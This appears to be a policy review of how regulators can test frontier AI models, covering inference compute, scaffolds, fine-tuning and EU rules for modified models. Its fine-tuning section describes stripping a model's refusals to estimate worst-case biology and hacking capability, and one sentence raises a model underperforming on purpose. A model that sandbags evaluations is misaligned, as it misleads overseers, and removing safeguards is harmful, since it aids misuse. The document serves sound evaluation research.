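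A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 threshold, would match one trained with 10^25 if its user allowed only 25% to 56% more inference compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need 10 to 100 times as much. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because Villalobos and Atkinson found that gains often levelled off after a few orders of magnitude. Ord's factor of 10,000 may be past that point, although he expects companies to keep raising the level at which gains stop. The capture-the-flag results partly support this, since they were still rising at 50 million tokens.

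Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the exchange rate between training and inference compute on recent models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an August 2026 analysis written during a MIRI fellowship. The analysis groups benchmark results by training compute and tokens used, then averages the ten best models in each group. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models in the 10^24 FLOP group needed 1.6 million tokens and models in the 10^25 group needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure fits the range from Villalobos and Atkinson.

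However, averages over the best models are a weak basis for an exchange rate. The ten best models at one budget may not be the ten best at another, so the curve doesn't show what happens when a given model gets more tokens. A group with many models will also tend to have a better top ten than a group with few, even if the typical model is no better. Newer models use better training methods as well as more tokens, so the curve also reflects algorithmic progress. The finding that scores level off or fall at the highest token counts has the same weakness, since the models that write the most may be worse models.

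Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two open-weight models avoids most of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took about 9 times as much training compute. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, whereas the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier benchmark. If that pattern is general, then on the hardest tasks extra tokens are a poor substitute for training compute, which would limit how much a small model could achieve by using more tokens. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, each tested at three reasoning settings.

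Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference compute weakens training-compute thresholds but leaves them usable, because models with more training compute still do better at any inference budget. Ord gives a similar reason for keeping them: heavily trained models benefit from inference compute too, so the most capable models will probably still exceed them.

Both arguments are about rank, so they apply well to the AI Act, whose target moves with the frontier, but much less to a law aimed at a fixed danger. By Ruiloba Portilla's figures, using 14 times as many tokens at inference can make up for a 90% cut in a model's training compute. Better methods reduce the training compute needed by a factor of six each year, so they achieve the same saving in about 15 months. If the two effects are independent, they multiply, so after 15 months a user with the larger token budget could match an old model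 using one trained with a hundredth of the compute.

The evidence for that multiplication is weak because the exchange rate comes from exam questions rather than dangerous tasks. An agency that already tests a yearly sample of models from both sides of the threshold could get better evidence by running them on hacking tasks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. If the smaller models' scores level off well below the point considered dangerous, a compute threshold remains a reasonable filter. If their scores keep rising towards that point, the share of dangerous models the threshold misses depends mainly on how much attackers can spend.

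### Counting inference in regulation

The EU's threshold leaves out inference compute, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds no obligation triggered by inference in the revoked 2023 US executive order or Britain's non-binding code either. According to Ord, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out the duties for the most advanced models, does require developers to account for inference compute. But those duties begin only once a model is in the systemic-risk class, so they don't help identify models that the threshold missed.

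A law can't just add inference compute to the training total, because each user chooses how much to use. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold instead. A law could cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above 10^24 FLOP that its developer has trained to reason at length. This would cover more of the models that matter, but Ord concedes that it would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear. It might also add little precision, since developers now train most leading models to reason at length and the lower threshold could end up applying to nearly all developers.

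Regulators could also monitor computation as people use it. Ansari rates twenty ways of doing so, including checks on cloud customers and technical proof of which model a company is running. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But Ansari judges none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and those that depend on a cloud company or another platform are less effective when people run open-weight models on their own hardware. Ord adds that inference, unlike training, can be spread over many small data centres, which makes it harder to monitor.

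Ord also suggests defining thresholds by what a model can do with a large inference budget. The AI Act allows this because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, but California's SB 53 does not. Such a rule would need to state the budget, the number of attempts and the feedback, since all three changed the scores in the UK study. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every model over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve.

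The top of that range would need regular revision. During 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit for FrontierMath from 100,000 to 1 million tokens, and models' scores were still improving well beyond that. A limit in dollars would partly adjust by itself. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of general capability falls by a factor of about 73 a year, though the estimate is very uncertain. At that rate, the same sum would pay for a much more demanding test each year.

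## Tools and scaffolds

A larger token budget is most useful to a model that can run programs, open files or search the web as it works. The scaffold passes the model's requests to these tools and returns the results. Changing the scaffold can move a model's test score by tens of points.

### One task, with and without a scaffold

Hardy and colleagues reproduce a spreadsheet question from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants. The assistant receives an Excel file of a fast-food chain's sales and must calculate the total from food, excluding drinks, in dollars and cents.

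A bare model receives only the text of the question and can't open the file. It earns no points whether it outputs instructions for adding up the columns, a request for the numbers, or a made-up total.

In a scaffold, the run might begin with the software sending the model the question and a description of its tools, one of which runs Python. The model writes a short program to print the spreadsheet. The software runs the program and adds the output, which has columns for burgers, salads, fries and soda, to the text the model reads. The model identifies soda as the only drink, writes a second program to add up the other columns, and submits the resulting total.

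Here the model contributed the plan and the judgement about soda, while the scaffold contributed file access and reliable arithmetic. Smaller design choices can also affect the result. If the software shows only the first fifty rows, the total may be wrong. If the first program crashes, the model can easily fix it only if the software returns the error message. If the instructions don't mention the answer format, the model may submit a sentence when the answer should be a bare number. Some models handle these problems better than others, so a scaffold can change how models rank as well as their scores.

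### Three scaffolds on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered hypotheses before collecting data, then compared three scaffolds on five models. In the simplest, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plans, uses the tools, then checks the answer and tries again if it looks wrong. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a full plan without using tools, then starts afresh to carry it out.

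Each model attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times in each scaffold. The table shows the share of correct answers on Level 2, counting crashed runs as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
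| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace's headline result is a gap of 28 points for Opus, twice the 14 points in the table, because it excludes 314 runs spoiled by a software fault. Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the client software couldn't read. The spoiled runs all used Anthropic's models in the two planning scaffolds. Without those runs, Opus scores 84% with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct.

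But dropping the spoiled runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That is doubtful, because the fault tended to occur after the software had removed earlier web addresses from the model's context to save space. This happens in long runs, which probably involve harder questions. The true gap is therefore likely to be between 14 and 28 points. Opus ranks third in every column of the table, but leaving out the spoiled runs moves it to first with planner-actor-rater.

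The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Comparing the planning scaffolds with each other is cleaner because their tools were identical, and which one did better depended on the model. Haiku did 20 points better with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini did 11 points worse. An agency that uses one scaffold for every model will therefore favour some models.

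Extra computation doesn't explain why the planning scaffolds often did better. On Level 2 they averaged 9 and 6 tool calls per attempt, compared with 22 for ReAct, and the models wrote less text. When a tool call failed, the model still reached the right answer in 57% and 51% of attempts with the planning scaffolds, compared with 38% with ReAct.

Starace had forecast that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this held on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, excluding the spoiled runs. It failed on Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, possibly because Opus answered more than 80% of the easier Level 1 questions with every scaffold, which left little room for a better one to help. If so, the gap will reappear on any test that is hard enough for the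 model, and tests of dangerous capabilities are meant to be hard. Capability doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because GPT-5.5's was only 6 points on Level 2.

Another forecast was that planning first would help with attached documents, as in the spreadsheet question. That forecast also failed, but only sixteen questions had such attachments, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct. Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning switched off to limit costs, so the gaps may differ in normal use.

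For an agency, much of this is a problem of where to set the cut-off. Suppose a test of dangerous skills gave the scores in the table, and the agency counted a model as dangerous if it reached 60% with any of the three scaffolds. Testing with ReAct alone would flag Gemini and GPT-5.5 but miss Sonnet and Opus, half of the dangerous models. Lowering the ReAct cut-off to 50% would catch Sonnet and Opus without flagging Haiku.

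### Do models keep their order?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether model rankings hold when the scaffold changes. Ndzomga reports rank correlations above 0.90 on unseen scaffolds, even where R² drops below 0.65. Hardy and colleagues find that agreement between scaffolds ranges from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the benchmark. Both use data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. Their findings differ most on Online Mind2Web, a shared benchmark of tasks on live websites, where Ndzomga's preferred method has a rank correlation of 0.91 on held-out scaffolds, while Hardy and colleagues put the agreement between scaffolds at 0.15.

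Ndzomga ranks whole agents, model and scaffold together, and predicts each agent's rank on the full benchmark from its results on some of the tasks. A scaffold counts as "unseen" if Ndzomga chose those tasks without using results from it. The agent's scores on the chosen tasks and on the full benchmark still come from the same scaffold, so if that scaffold happens to suit the model, it raises both.

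Hardy and colleagues instead ask whether two scaffolds would put the same models in the same order on the same tasks. They call this inter-scaffold reliability and calculate it as

(σ²_M + σ²_MT / n) / (σ²_M + σ²_MT / n + σ²_MA + σ²_e / n)

As before, σ²_M is the variance between models and σ²_MA is the variance from the interaction between models and scaffolds. The new terms are σ²_MT, the extra variance that arises because some tasks suit some models better than others, and σ²_e, the remaining noise. Here n is now the number of tasks. With many tasks, only σ²_M and σ²_MA matter, and the formula reduces to the earlier ceiling for a test with one scaffold. If σ²_MA is five times σ²_M, the agreement is about 0.17.

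Both results can be right, as a hypothetical case shows. Model P scores 60% with the first scaffold and 40% with the second, while model Q scores 40% with the first and 60% with the second. Half of the tasks would be enough to tell the agents that score 60% from those that score 40%, so Ndzomga's method would work well. But the ranking of the two models would reverse when the scaffold changed.

Ndzomga's proposed explanation is that it is hard to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model past a much stronger one. This is plausible when models differ greatly in capability. In the GAIA table, Gemini and GPT-5.5 are the only pair that swaps places. But Ndzomga's experiment didn't compare the same models across scaffolds, so it can't confirm the explanation.

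The figures from Hardy and colleagues are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.58 for Online Mind2Web, and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers and agreement was highest. Low agreement can also come from range restriction, when the models being compared are close in ability. Still, some benchmarks seem much more sensitive to the scaffold than others. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity on τ-bench, a customer-service test. Switching among its four built-in scaffolds moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the ranking of models.

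Hardy and colleagues find that existing tests rank complete products with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, so an agency that wants such a ranking can save money by running each product on a well-chosen part of a benchmark. For the underlying models, reliability is only 0.15 to 0.84, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it by 0.10 at most. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helps more, raising the projected reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. This works for a general capability score, but an agency concerned only with hacking can't include benchmarks for customer service or competitive programming, so it needs to test with more scaffolds.

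Scaffolds can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total score, which matters if one of those tasks is dangerous. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the choice of scaffold affects which tasks an agent solves more than the choice of model does.

### Models tuned to one scaffold

Developers often train a model on recordings of another model working in a particular scaffold, and the trained model may work badly in other scaffolds. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four tuned open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, in several programming scaffolds. These included OpenHands, the source of most open training data, and mini-swe-agent, a minimal program of about 100 lines. One of the models, Nex-N1, was trained on recordings in many formats rather than from a single scaffold, but it still did much worse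 in two of the other scaffolds than in OpenHands. The OpenHands figures for the tuned models are previously reported scores, not results from new runs.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 37.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 15.6% | 26.2% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 20.4% | 35.8% |
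| Qwen3-32B, before tuning | 29.0% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 18.4% |

The ranking of the four tuned models nearly reverses between OpenHands and Claude Code. SERA-32B goes from first to last, and five of the six pairs swap order, which gives a Kendall's τ of −0.67. The OpenHands scores are all within 5 points of each other, so modest differences in how the change of scaffold affected each model were enough to reorder them.

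SWE-Lego scores 8.4% on OpenCode because it writes its tool requests in a format that OpenCode can't parse. In most runs, OpenCode found no action to carry out. A tester who took 8.4% as a measure of the model's ability would conclude that tuning had made it worse than the original Qwen3-32B, although it beats the original by more than 20 points in every other scaffold. A user could probably fix the problem with a small program that converts the requests. Before recording a low score, a tester should therefore check how many of the model's requests the scaffold parsed.

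Thangarajah and colleagues attribute these differences to tuning, because the untuned models' scores vary by fewer points across scaffolds. But the contrast largely disappears when the variation is measured as a ratio. The original Qwen3-32B scores 3.6 times as much in its best scaffold as in its worst, compared with 2.1 times for SERA-32B and 3.3 times for Nex-N1. Only SWE-Lego, with its format problem, has a larger ratio. Tuning clearly raised scores more in some scaffolds than in others, but these results don't show that an untuned model's score is unaffected by the scaffold.

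### Safety scores in a scaffold

Companies usually measure bias, truthfulness and refusals by questioning a model without a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether the scores hold when the model runs in one, using six models from six developers and 60,112 scored answers. The tests covered social bias, common misconceptions, refusal of harmful and harmless requests, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: ReAct, map-reduce, and a two-agent setup in which a critic reviews the first answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has separate workers answer them and combines the results.

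On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set beforehand for equivalence. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer in every 14.

Much of this seems to come from the question format. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. The workers then answered an open question, and the final step had to match their answers to options the workers had never seen. A lower score may therefore mean that the procedure garbled the question, not that the model became more biased or sycophantic.

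To measure the effect of format alone, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the safety score by 4.8 points on the bias test and by 19.6 points on the sycophancy test. GPT-5.2 looked least sycophantic with the options, and Claude Opus 4.6 did without them. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, whereas another model judged the open ones, so these gaps reflect the grading as well as the format and don't show that models behave more safely without options. Gringras found that another grading method, counting refusals by keyword, would have changed the conclusion in four of five cases.

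Individual models also differ widely from these averages. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. In y = αx + β + ε, the average shift β is moderate but the variation between models, ε, is very large, so no single correction would make bare-model scores valid for map-reduce.

The reassuring result for ReAct also covers only a narrow kind of tool use. The only tools were a calculator, a search over the question's own text and a scratchpad, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs. In the other runs the scaffold called the model only once, so they differed little from a direct answer. The result is almost no evidence about a model with a browser and a command line, which can do harm by acting as well as by answering.

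In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) study a different property: whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions and doubts. They compared three frontier models in four set-ups, from a plain chatbot to one instructed to give such help. Coders who didn't know which set-up they were reading scored 180 transcripts. The same instructions lifted one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. With an average of 15 transcripts per combination, the effect sizes are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from the bottom of the scale to the top. The result suggests that a safety prompt proven on one model may not work on another. None of the 16 benchmarks they examined scores this property, so those benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem.

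### What a test can certify

A test in one scaffold can certify a system, meaning a particular model with its scaffold, tools and way of handling long runs. If the provider keeps the model but changes any of the rest, the certificate no longer applies to the product. Laws such as the AI Act classify models, so an agency also needs to know what it can conclude about the model itself.

A test with a scaffold can establish a minimum level of capability. If a model breaks into a test network with some scaffold, it can do at least that much with that help. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with another scaffold. An agency should therefore compare the best result from several scaffolds with its danger threshold, and treat even that result as a lower bound, since scaffolds improve over time.

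A high score belongs to the model only if the model did the work, and Zhang and colleagues found a case where it hadn't. In their benchmark ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records by itself, and the grader looked mainly at the format of the submission. Two frontier models both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When Zhang and colleagues left those decisions to the model and checked the records against the true ones, eight models spread out from 0.97 to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making only one of the two changes did not give a usable ranking. (Some of the zeros may reflect trouble copying out long lists of records rather than bad decisions.)

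They conclude that a score describes the model only if the scaffold lets the model make the decisions that the test is supposed to measure. An agency can check this easily by running the same scaffold with a weak model, or with no model. If the score stays high, it comes mainly from the scaffold, and the agency should worry about who has the scaffold.

To certify safety, an agency needs the worst result across the scaffolds people use, because a good score in one scaffold doesn't show that the model is safe in the others. Getting that result is feasible for a finished product whose provider controls the scaffold, but not for an open-weight model or one sold through an API to customers who build their own scaffolds. For those models, an agency can certify a minimum level of capability, but not safe behavior in untested scaffolds.

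## Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, unlike a new scaffold, changes the model's parameters, so the developer's test results may no longer apply to the model people are using. Most people who fine-tune a model want something harmless, such as a better customer-service bot, and any loss of safety is accidental. A few may want to make the model more dangerous.

### Safety drift after ordinary tuning

By 2024, researchers had found that tuning on harmless instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, both long superseded, answer more harmful requests. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found similar damage in later models tuned on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. After tuning, Gemma 3 12B gave harmful answers to 24% of the requests in one safety test, and Phi-3 medium to 62%. Removing the examples that the paper's method rated riskiest cut those rates to 9% and 17%, while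 removing examples at random only cut them to 22% and 59%. The paper also warns that an example rated harmless using one model can still make another less safe, so a regulator couldn't check a dataset on one model and approve it for all.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how repeatable such measurements are. They tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and a similar dataset, Dolly, with all safety-related questions removed. They did each run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data and, with some extra runs, ended up with 150 tuned versions. Another model then judged whether each version complied with the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

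Tuning made both models comply more often, whichever dataset was used, but the size of the increase varied. It varied most for Llama tuned on Dolly, which complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests across five seeds. The lowest and highest runs differed by about 40 requests, although they used the same data, settings and training compute. An agency with a limit of 78% would pass one and fail the other. This spread suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, so even the average of five runs would have a standard error of nearly 2 points.

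Sampling adds more noise. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, made the tuned Llama models comply more often on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. One tuned model refused a hateful request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another.

Fraser and colleagues also tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Compliance rose far less, which suggests that most of the damage comes from the new content rather than from tuning itself. Mistral's answers to hate-speech requests became more toxic after tuning, but the average toxicity of Llama's answers changed much less, even though it complied more often. A weak model may agree to write an insult and then produce something harmless, so compliance can overstate harm.

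GPT-4o-mini became safer after the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service. They suspect OpenAI adds safeguards during tuning or when the model answers. Results from open-weight models therefore may not apply to models tuned through such a service, and outside testers can't easily separate the effect of the tuning from that of any added safeguards.

### When the judge misreads a tuned model

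The same group at Canada's National Research Council followed this up with a broader study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026). The researchers fine-tuned four models on five datasets and gave them 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, classified the answers.

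Software can check the answers in four of the datasets: GSM8k (school mathematics), Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a text). The table covers the tuned version that did best at its new task and shows the share of its answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

| Model | Before tuning | GSM8k | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
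|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Llama Guard rated Qwen 4B much safer after tuning on true-or-false questions and much more dangerous after tuning on ARC, a set of school science questions. These ratings may be misleading, because ARC's training answers are single letters and the tuned Qwen models often answered safety prompts with single letters too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The researchers conclude that those labels reflected a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety.

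A short calculation shows how large this error can be. If p is the true share of harmful answers, s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

a = sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose 5% of answers are harmful both before and after tuning, and the judge catches 90% of them each time. Before tuning, it also wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, so the measured rate is 6.4%. If tuning produces odd replies and the judge then wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers, the measured rate rises to 33%, although the model is no more harmful. These numbers are invented, but the increase is about the same size as Qwen 8B's after fine-tuning on ARC.

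Fine-tuning changes the four models' safety ranking less than it changes their scores. All six pairs of models keep their order after tuning on Science10k, and five do after GSM8k or ARC. Only two do after BoolQ, which moves Qwen 4B from least safe to safest, though this result may reflect one-word replies. With only four models and several near-ties, these results are weak evidence that the ranking is stable.

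Judges can disagree even when the answers make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models tuned on Alpaca with both Llama Guard, which rates harmfulness, and the SORRY-Bench judge, which checks only whether a model complied. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it. For Llama 1B, harmfulness often fell as training went on while compliance rose.

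This could explain part of a conflict between the two Canadian studies. The earlier one found that compliance stayed at its raised level or rose further with more passes through the data, while the later one found that harmfulness generally rose at first and then fell. The studies also used different models and datasets, but a researcher could reach either conclusion about Llama 1B depending on which judge they used.

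The choice of test prompts can also reverse a result. Llama 8B tuned on GSM8k was clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on 500 plainly malicious requests from another benchmark, BeaverTails, so a company could truthfully report either result.

### Validating the test again

A safety test that worked on the original model therefore needs checking again on the tuned one. The agency should have people label a sample of the tuned model's own answers as harmful, harmless or incoherent, and compare these labels with the judge's. In principle it can then correct the measured rate by solving the equation for p:

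p = (a − f) / (s − f)

This correction is unreliable when f is large. If f is 30%, estimated from 200 labelled harmless answers, its standard error is about 3 points, which becomes about 5 points in p, so the corrected rate would be 5%, plus or minus 5 points. A better approach is to remove incoherent answers first and report their share separately. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under another language model, because high values help to identify such answers.

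Removing them doesn't show that the model is safe, however. A model that answers every question with a letter might pick a harmful option if the request were multiple-choice, so the prompts should match the way people will use the model. Fraser and colleagues add that testers should cover every sampling setting available to users and repeat the measurements. An agency that wants to judge a tuning method, not just one finished model, also needs several runs with different seeds.

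Methods for preserving safety during tuning need the same checks. One such method, SafeLoRA, adjusts the changes to a model's parameters so that they interfere less with its safety training. In the Canadian study, it cut Llama 8B's rate of unsafe answers after tuning on GSM8k from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. But when Qwen 8B was tuned on Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave unsafe answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the version tuned without SafeLoRA, and was also less accurate.

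### Estimating the worst case before an open release

If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove its refusals, so the refusal rate at release is weak evidence of what a malicious user could do with it. Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI made private versions without refusals and trained some of them further in biology or cybersecurity.

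Such an estimate depends on the attacker it assumes. OpenAI assumed a skilled team with good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions, which are whether fine-tuning by such a team could bring the model to "High" capability and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. In biology, "High" capability means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

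Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its general test scores. Further training raised many of its biology scores, partly because it no longer refused. On one test of written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the tuned version beat the expert baseline. A regulator who saw only the released model's score would have badly underestimated the model. The tuned version was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

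OpenAI compared the tuned model with o3, a closed model it had rated below High and has since superseded. The tuned model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, but the two scored about the same on average on tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, so the gap depends on the choice of tests. In cybersecurity, the extra training produced at most a slight gain, within the margin of error. All the models, including o3, scored zero on simulated network attacks unless they received hints, so the runs without hints can't show whether any of them had moved closer to succeeding.

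OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the tuned versions did not reach High. This is reasonable evidence that a similar attacker using similar methods would also have fallen short of High at the time. But fine-tuning, like testing with a scaffold, gives only a lower bound on the model's capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets, better scaffolds or other kinds of training might have achieved more. The estimate would also be too low if the model underperformed on purpose.

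If testers fine-tune a model and it scores 62 against a danger threshold of 70, the released model is below the threshold only if the testers missed less than 8 points of capability. An agency could get some idea of how much they missed by asking a second team to fine-tune the model independently, and by checking whether scores were still rising when training stopped.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss-120b with other open-weight models to estimate how much risk its release added. On most of its biology tests, an existing open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI did not give the other models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much its own release added. But small additions can accumulate. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60, the danger threshold is 68, and three releases each raise the best score by 3 points. The third release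 crosses the threshold, although none of the three is a large advance. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

### When a modified model counts as new

When someone fine-tunes another company's model, a regulator has to decide who is responsible for the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a general principle and a numerical rule for deciding this. Under the principle, as quoted by PYMNTS, a company becomes the provider of a model it modifies only if there is "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

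Under the numerical rule, a modification counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure should set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. In the earlier example of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a customer would have to use more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP on tuning to cross the threshold. If the model has 150 billion parameters, that means about 3.3 trillion tokens of training text.

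The rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. Further training by the original provider never creates a new model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. A company that exceeds the threshold generally has to document only its own modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

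These numbers date from July 2025 and may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities, and changing the 10^25 threshold would presumably alter the figure for models with systemic risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) announced new guidance on general-purpose models at the end of July 2026, but the European Commission's page still offered the 2025 guidelines in August.

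The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that, under these rules, a change of purpose can be enough to trigger new duties. That test is hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another of the Joint Research Centre's six studies, propose measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed. Their preferred method gives the original and modified models a score in each of several broad abilities and adds up the differences:

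d = Σ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

where Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's score in ability i and Cₐ,ᵢ is the modified model's. If d exceeds some threshold, the modified model could count as new. The study leaves that threshold to policymakers.

The four abilities, taken from *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, are attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. None of them covers what a model tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of these tendencies but leave that to future work.

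The sum also gives more weight to broad changes than to narrow ones. If an update improves all four abilities by 0.3, d is 1.2, while a change of 1.0 in one ability gives a d of 1.0. Using the largest single change instead would reverse the order, with values of 0.3 and 1.0. The study uses the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. For a regulator worried about one dangerous skill, the maximum seems the better choice, provided the profile includes that skill.

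An alternative is to compare the two models' answers question by question. The study suggests a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of about 65%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.71, where 1 means identical answers. CAPA can detect a narrow change, but only if the questions cover it. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

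### A small run that changes a lot

Tuning Qwen 4B on ARC took only 2,201 short examples. Five passes through them required at most about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, by the approximation C ≈ 6PD. This is less than 1/400,000 of the lower of the two fallback thresholds, yet the model began answering open questions with single letters. The table compares how the rules would probably treat this run and three other modifications.

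| Modification | Compute rule | Sum of ability changes | Question-by-question agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on single-letter answers | Same model | New, if the tests require written answers | Possibly the same, on multiple-choice tests |
| Removing refusals cheaply | Same model | Same model | Same, unless the questions include harmful requests |
| A short run that improves only hacking | Same model | Probably the same | New only if the questions cover hacking |
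| A very long run with little effect | New model | Same model | Same model |

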